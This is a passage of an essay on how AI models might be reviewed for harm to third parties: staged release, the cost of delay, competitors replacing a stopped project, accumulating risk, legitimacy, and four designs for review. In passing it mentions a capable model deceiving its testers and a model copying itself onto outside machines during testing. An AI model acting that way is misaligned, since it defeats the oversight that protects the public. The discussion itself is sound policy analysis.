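Congress may create a more suitable power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. The three bills before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three because government evaluators would test a model even before the company used it internally. The government's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost immediately, but most of the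 other measures would take 18 months to start.

American law therefore does not yet make developers justify these risks early enough. The SAFE AI Act could change that, but it would do so by creating an early review, so its success would hardly be an argument against having one.

### Predicting what a general-purpose model will do

In 1980, the philosopher David Collingridge gave the classic objection to early review. While a technology is new and easy to change, people don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that many writers cite the dilemma without reading Collingridge's answers to it.

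General-purpose AI makes prediction even harder. A reviewer of a sleeping pill knows that people will take it to sleep, but the 30 million customers in the example could use the model for almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that cheating with AI in schools and universities went from negligible to widespread within a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that governments that act too early may adopt useless or even harmful measures.

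However, the difficulty depends on the harm. A reviewer can ask whether the test computers are connected to the internet without a theory of society. The company can also test for unfair treatment of tenants before release, though it can't test for job losses. So while Collingridge's dilemma makes it unreasonable to expect a forecast of how many translators will have work in five years, it is a poor reason to skip checks on bias or the internet connection.

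Collingridge himself advised making mistakes easier to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that this means keeping several options open, proceeding in small steps, and preferring technologies whose errors people can discover quickly and fix cheaply. Van de Poel turns similar ideas into conditions for introducing a technology. Developers should first learn what they can by safer means, then expand gradually, monitor the effects and be willing to stop. The company could sell access to 10,000 people before it sells to 30 million, and check monthly how customers use the model. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where an employer could try a system in one department first.

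Van de Poel also warns that people who try to anticipate everything may concentrate on exciting but unlikely disasters. In nanotechnology, for example, people worried about tiny robots consuming all matter on the planet and neglected more ordinary problems.

Releasing a model in small steps also has limits. A trial with ten thousand customers won't change what translators earn, so it can't show the effect of 30 million. If the company publishes the model's weights, it can't take them back. Nor does a gradual release prevent a disaster that happens at the first step. Häggström argues that tests can't cover every situation a model will meet, that a capable model might deceive its testers, and that testing already means letting some people use the model. For a harm as severe as an epidemic, the reviewer would have to demand good evidence of safety before even a limited release, and accept that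 this will sometimes delay a safe model.

Researchers have proposed two ways to learn more. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests behavioural experiments on technologies that do not exist yet. For example, a researcher could give letting agents a mock-up of a screening tool and see how often they overrule it. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that prior approval has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and that reviewers should also look at a project afterwards. A review six months after release would come too late for the first tenants, but it could help later ones, and it would show reviewers which of their predictions were wrong.

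### What a review costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback. Stanford's panel takes only a week or two, but a thorough check of a powerful model could take months. Suppose the model would save 100 lives a month by improving diagnoses. A three-month review would then result in 300 more deaths, and would be worthwhile only if it could be expected to prevent more harm than that. Reviewers could shorten the delay by starting while the company is still training the model and by working to a deadline.

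Reviewers may also block projects for political reasons, as the dispute over gun control research suggests. If AI models needed government permission, officials might delay a model because they disliked its answers about the government. This risk is greatest when the law lets reviewers consider any effect on society. Limiting reviewers to a short list of harms, requiring written reasons and allowing appeals to a court would all reduce this risk, though they would also slow the process.

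The opposite danger is capture, in which reviewers come to serve the company they are supposed to check. The company has the information, may pay the reviewers and may later offer them jobs. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought experts tended to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work. A captured review can be worse than none, because it reassures people without protecting them. Paying reviewers from a common fund and preventing the company from choosing them would help.

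However, the 272 experts expected all 24 risks in the survey to be less severe if companies and governments adopted cost-effective precautions. Even then, they gave every risk more than a 5 percent probability of catastrophic harm, and five of them more than 10 percent. These are opinions about precautions in general, not measurements of what reviews achieve. There is no good estimate of how much harm a review of AI projects would prevent.

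#### Replacement by a competitor

The most serious objection is that stopping one project may achieve nothing because a competitor will do the same work. Partly for this reason, Anthropic dropped a safety pledge in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

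Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The strength of the objection depends on how likely a competitor is to fill the gap and how harmful its model would be. Suppose the company's model would do 100 units of harm, and there is an 80 percent chance that a competitor will fill the gap if reviewers stop the project. If the competitor's model would be equally harmful, stopping the project prevents 100 − (0.8 × 100), or 20, units of expected harm. If the competitor is more careless and its model would do 130 units of harm, the result is 100 − (0.8 × 130), or −4, so stopping the project increases expected harm by 4 units.

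But reviewers can do more than stop a project. If they require safeguards that lower its harm from 100 units to 60, they prevent 40 units without leaving a gap for a competitor to fill. The replacement argument therefore applies to refusing projects, not to reviewing them, unless the safeguards are so expensive that customers leave for a more careless company. The argument also gives little reason to skip precautions during testing. A competitor's project would not make breaking into the dental clinic any more acceptable, and keeping a test computer off the internet seldom drives customers away.

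Whether competitors would fill the gap is a factual question. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a country has no urgent need to race if its rivals are not planning to build AGI quickly. Fear of competition can also create it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this argument about companies that might mistreat digital copies of human minds to stay ahead. If each company assumes the others will do it anyway, they all will. Häggström compares this reasoning to that of someone who always refuses to cooperate and so helps bring about the result nobody wants.

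That is a fair criticism of the companies, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide what to do when competitors really are racing. The better answer is to apply the same rules to all developers. Anthropic itself says the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge their arguments for safety. A legislature can arrange this within one country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that it is much harder across borders, and opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of falling behind.

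### Small shares of a large harm

Suppose a country has 40,000 translators, and 200 companies each release a model that takes over a little of their work. Each model puts 100 translators, or 0.25 percent, out of a job. A reviewer who asks whether one of these projects will have more than a negligible effect on the profession will probably say no. If all 200 reviewers say no and the models are released, 20,000 translators, half the profession, lose their jobs.

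Each of those reviewers made a mistake, because the loss of 100 jobs is not negligible. It looks small only in comparison with the size of the profession. Part of the solution is to count the people affected instead of measuring the loss as a percentage.

Counting doesn't help, though, if the other 199 companies would take over the work of any company that dropped out. Stopping one project would then save no jobs, and every company could truthfully say that its own model made no difference. Reviewing projects one at a time can't solve this. Similarly, one wood stove hardly affects the air in a valley, but 3,000 may make it unhealthy, so it makes more sense to set a smoke standard for every stove than to ask each household whether its own fire matters. A government could charge every AI company a small levy based on how much people use its models, and spend the money on retraining translators.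 Nobody would have to prove which model had replaced which translator. Reviewers of individual projects could still help by making companies report how people use their models, so that someone can add up the effects.

Small chances of disaster accumulate over repeated releases. Häggström discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Aaronson puts his at 2 percent for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, the chance that humanity survived 35 releases would be 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49 percent.

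To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent. No existing test can measure a probability that small. The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If they all depend on the same uncertain fact, such as whether a common training method is safe, a series of safe releases is some evidence that the next one will be safe. Even so, someone has to keep track of the total risk, and a committee that sees only one company's projects can't.

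Sometimes the combined harm is worse than its parts would suggest. Suppose ten letting agents each wrongly reject 10 percent of good tenants, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all ten will reject a given good tenant is one in ten billion. If all ten switch to the same model, with the same error rate and the same criteria, that chance rises to 10 percent. Reviewers looking at any one agent would find that nothing had changed. Reviewers looking at the model are more likely to catch the problem, because they can consider what happens if every agent uses it.

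### Who may accept a risk for everyone

A reviewer who decides that a risk is acceptable accepts it on behalf of people who have never heard of the review, and needs some right to do so. The reviewer cannot ask each person for consent because, as Häggström and van de Poel both note, giving everyone a right to refuse would stop any project that affects many people.

An older proposal in engineering ethics was to have a group of people with similar interests consent on behalf of the rest. Van de Poel doubts that this is consent. If the group must be unanimous, one member can still stop everything, and if a majority is enough, the minority has not agreed. The group may also lack the information it needs about a new technology, because nobody has it yet.

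Van de Poel would instead require approval by "democratically legitimized bodies". Because a majority might sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, the framework adds protections for those people. They should have some influence over how the experiment runs and be able to withdraw from it. Vulnerable people should get extra protection, and anyone who suffers irreversible harm should be compensated. Withdrawal is the hardest of these to provide, because a translator who refuses to use the model still works in a market where everybody else uses it.

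Häggström thinks AI companies have no such approval today, and that getting it would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. That is a demanding standard, since legislatures regularly pass valid laws on subjects that played no part in an election. A law that set limits on AI risk after public debate would largely meet the objection, but legislative inaction would not, just as it does not for the neighbours of a clinical trial.

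A company might answer that in a free country it doesn't need permission, and that a panel of professors or officials has no better right to refuse a model than the company has to release it. This is persuasive when the possible harm is small or easy to avoid. When the harm could be an epidemic, a company that releases the model decides for everyone else just as much as a panel that refuses it would, and the company has less of a mandate than an elected government. The panel's lack of a mandate is then a reason for elected bodies, rather than the company, to set the limit.

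There is no agreed limit. Aaronson's 2 percent equals 160 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Aaronson argues that the risk could be worth taking because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström judges the current risk to be well into double-digit percentages and says that an acceptable risk would be far lower, but gives no figure for it. Even a one in a million chance of killing everyone equals 8,000 expected deaths, though Häggström is cautious about relying on calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Neither view gives a reviewer authority over someone who disagrees.

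National borders make the problem worse, because a model released in California could harm people in Nigeria, who have no vote in the United States. The export order of June 2026 came from an elected government, but its stated purpose was national security, and it denied foreigners access. An international agreement would have a better claim to represent everyone, if countries could reach one.

Collingridge wanted rival groups to share power over technology, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected. A general-purpose model affects nearly everybody, and if translators, tenants, hospitals and software companies all had vetoes, the model would probably never be released.

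The more power reviewers have, the stronger the mandate they need. An advisory panel can manage with a fairly weak one, as long as it listens to the people concerned, because someone else makes the final decision, but a body that can refuse a project needs authority granted by law.

### Human rights instead of Belmont

Van de Poel takes principles that bioethicists developed for research on people and adapts them to whole societies. Mary Gray thinks this tradition is not enough for AI. In her essay in Issues in Science and Technology, she accepts the criticism that the Belmont principles are too individualistic, because they were designed for dealings between a researcher and a participant. A researcher could follow them perfectly and still harm the groups that a model is supposed to represent.

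Gray would keep the Belmont Report as a guide to how researchers treat the people who supply data, and use human rights to judge the results. Gray wants the products of research to be safe and fair for everyone, including people who supplied no data. Under that rule, a rejected tenant has the same standing as a tenant whose old records trained the model. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also starts from rights and asks whether AI that systematically violates them should be called innovation.

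The difference matters in practice when a harmful project has large benefits. A reviewer who extends Belmont's principle of beneficence weighs the harm to rejected tenants against the benefits to everyone who gains from the model, and enough small benefits might outweigh the harm. If the model rejects tenants because of their race, a reviewer who starts from human rights would say that no amount of convenience for letting agents can justify it. Starting from human rights protects small groups much better, and it lets reviewers rely on rights that many governments have already recognised rather than on their own view of what is good for society.

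Rights give less guidance on other harms. Translators have no right to keep their customers, so a rights-based review might ignore the work they lose. It is also unclear whether a one in a million chance of death violates anyone's right to life. If it does, much ordinary driving does too. If it doesn't, the reviewer still has to decide how high a chance is acceptable, which means weighing risks and benefits.

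Gray also wants the people a model represents to take part in the research. Gray's example is ASL Citizen, a project that collected about 84,000 videos of American Sign Language from native signers. The signers gave informed consent and could withdraw their videos, and people who sign helped run the project. This works well when a project concerns one community that can say what it wants. A model for 30 million customers affects too many groups for all of them to help run it, though the company could still consult tenants before it sold a screening tool to letting agents.

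The two approaches can work together. A review could use rights to rule out certain harms, such as racial discrimination, and weigh the remaining risks against the benefits.

### Four kinds of review for one project

An institution that decides to consider harm to third parties still has to choose how far its review should go. Four possible reviews would treat the company's general-purpose model very differently.

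| Kind of review | Break-in at the clinic | Help with a weapon | Wrongly rejected tenants | Translators' lost work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-related risks only | Can prevent it | Misses it after release | Misses them | Misses it |
| Severe and foreseeable harms only | Probably misses it | Can catch it | Misses them | Misses it |
| All societal effects, with advice but no veto | Can warn the company | Can warn the company | Can suggest tests | Can raise it, but one company can't solve it |
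| Public body with power to refuse | Can prevent it if review starts before testing | Can refuse the release | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

#### Process-related risks only

Reviewers would look only at the three weeks of testing. They would ask who had confirmed that the model could reach only the intended targets, who was watching the tests, and how the company would contact a victim. They could require the company to disconnect the computers. Their remit would also cover a model that copied itself onto outside machines during the tests, however severe the consequences.

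This review requires few resources and involves few political judgements, since almost everyone agrees that breaking into a dental clinic is wrong. Most of the objections about prediction, replacement and legitimacy apply only weakly to it. But the review ends when testing ends, so a carefully tested model would pass even if it later helped someone start an epidemic.

#### Severe and foreseeable harms only

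Reviewers would examine the model's ability to help with weapons or large cyberattacks and ask whether the company's safeguards were good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent audits of this general kind. Its list of risks includes information security failures and unintended behaviour that could cause large-scale harm. The list is deliberately limited, and AI's gradual effects on institutions and incentives "are not a design target".

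*Frontier AI Auditing* tested the list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that did not involve the most advanced systems or did not cause very significant harm. This is weaker support than it seems, because a database of incidents records events and would miss gradual harms such as the slow decline of a profession. Setting aside incidents that did not cause very significant harm also excludes cases like the clinic's break-in, which might be a disaster for the clinic but not for society.

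Still, a limited list lets reviewers spend their time on the harms that would be hardest to undo. Reviewers who know exactly what to look for are also less likely to block a project for political reasons. The drawback is that the review leaves out harms that aren't on the list, such as the harm to the 20,000 translators.

#### All societal effects, with advice but no veto

A panel like Stanford's could raise all four harms. It might suggest that the company test the model on rental applications, publish the error rates and bar rental agents from rejecting anyone without a human check. Bernstein and colleagues describe the aim as reducing harm rather than eliminating it. Because the panel can't stop anything, it needs less of a mandate, and its political opinions can do less damage.

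The company can ignore an advisory panel. Stanford's panel has influence because researchers need the grant, but the company in the example has its own money. Publishing the panel's advice and the company's reply might create enough pressure to get the rental tests done, since they would cost the company little. Relying on that pressure would be reckless in the case of the biological weapon, because a company that fears its competitors may decide to take the risk.

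#### A public body with power to refuse

A regulator could require changes and refuse the release if the company did not make them. It could apply the same rules to the company's domestic competitors, which would reduce the replacement problem. It would also see enough projects to notice when small harms were adding up.

How well a review protects third parties would depend heavily on when it takes place. If a model broke into a clinic's computer systems during testing, approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would come too late to stop it. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would start earlier and have a better chance of preventing the break-in.

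The regulator would also be the most expensive of the four and the most dangerous to get wrong. It could delay useful models, come under pressure from a president or grow too close to the companies it regulates. It would not cover foreign developers that did not sell in the country, or models too small to fall under the law. A law limited to catastrophic harm would not help the rejected tenants or the translators, while one that covered every effect on society would require officials to decide how many translators a useful model may put out of work, a decision on which Congress has given them no guidance.
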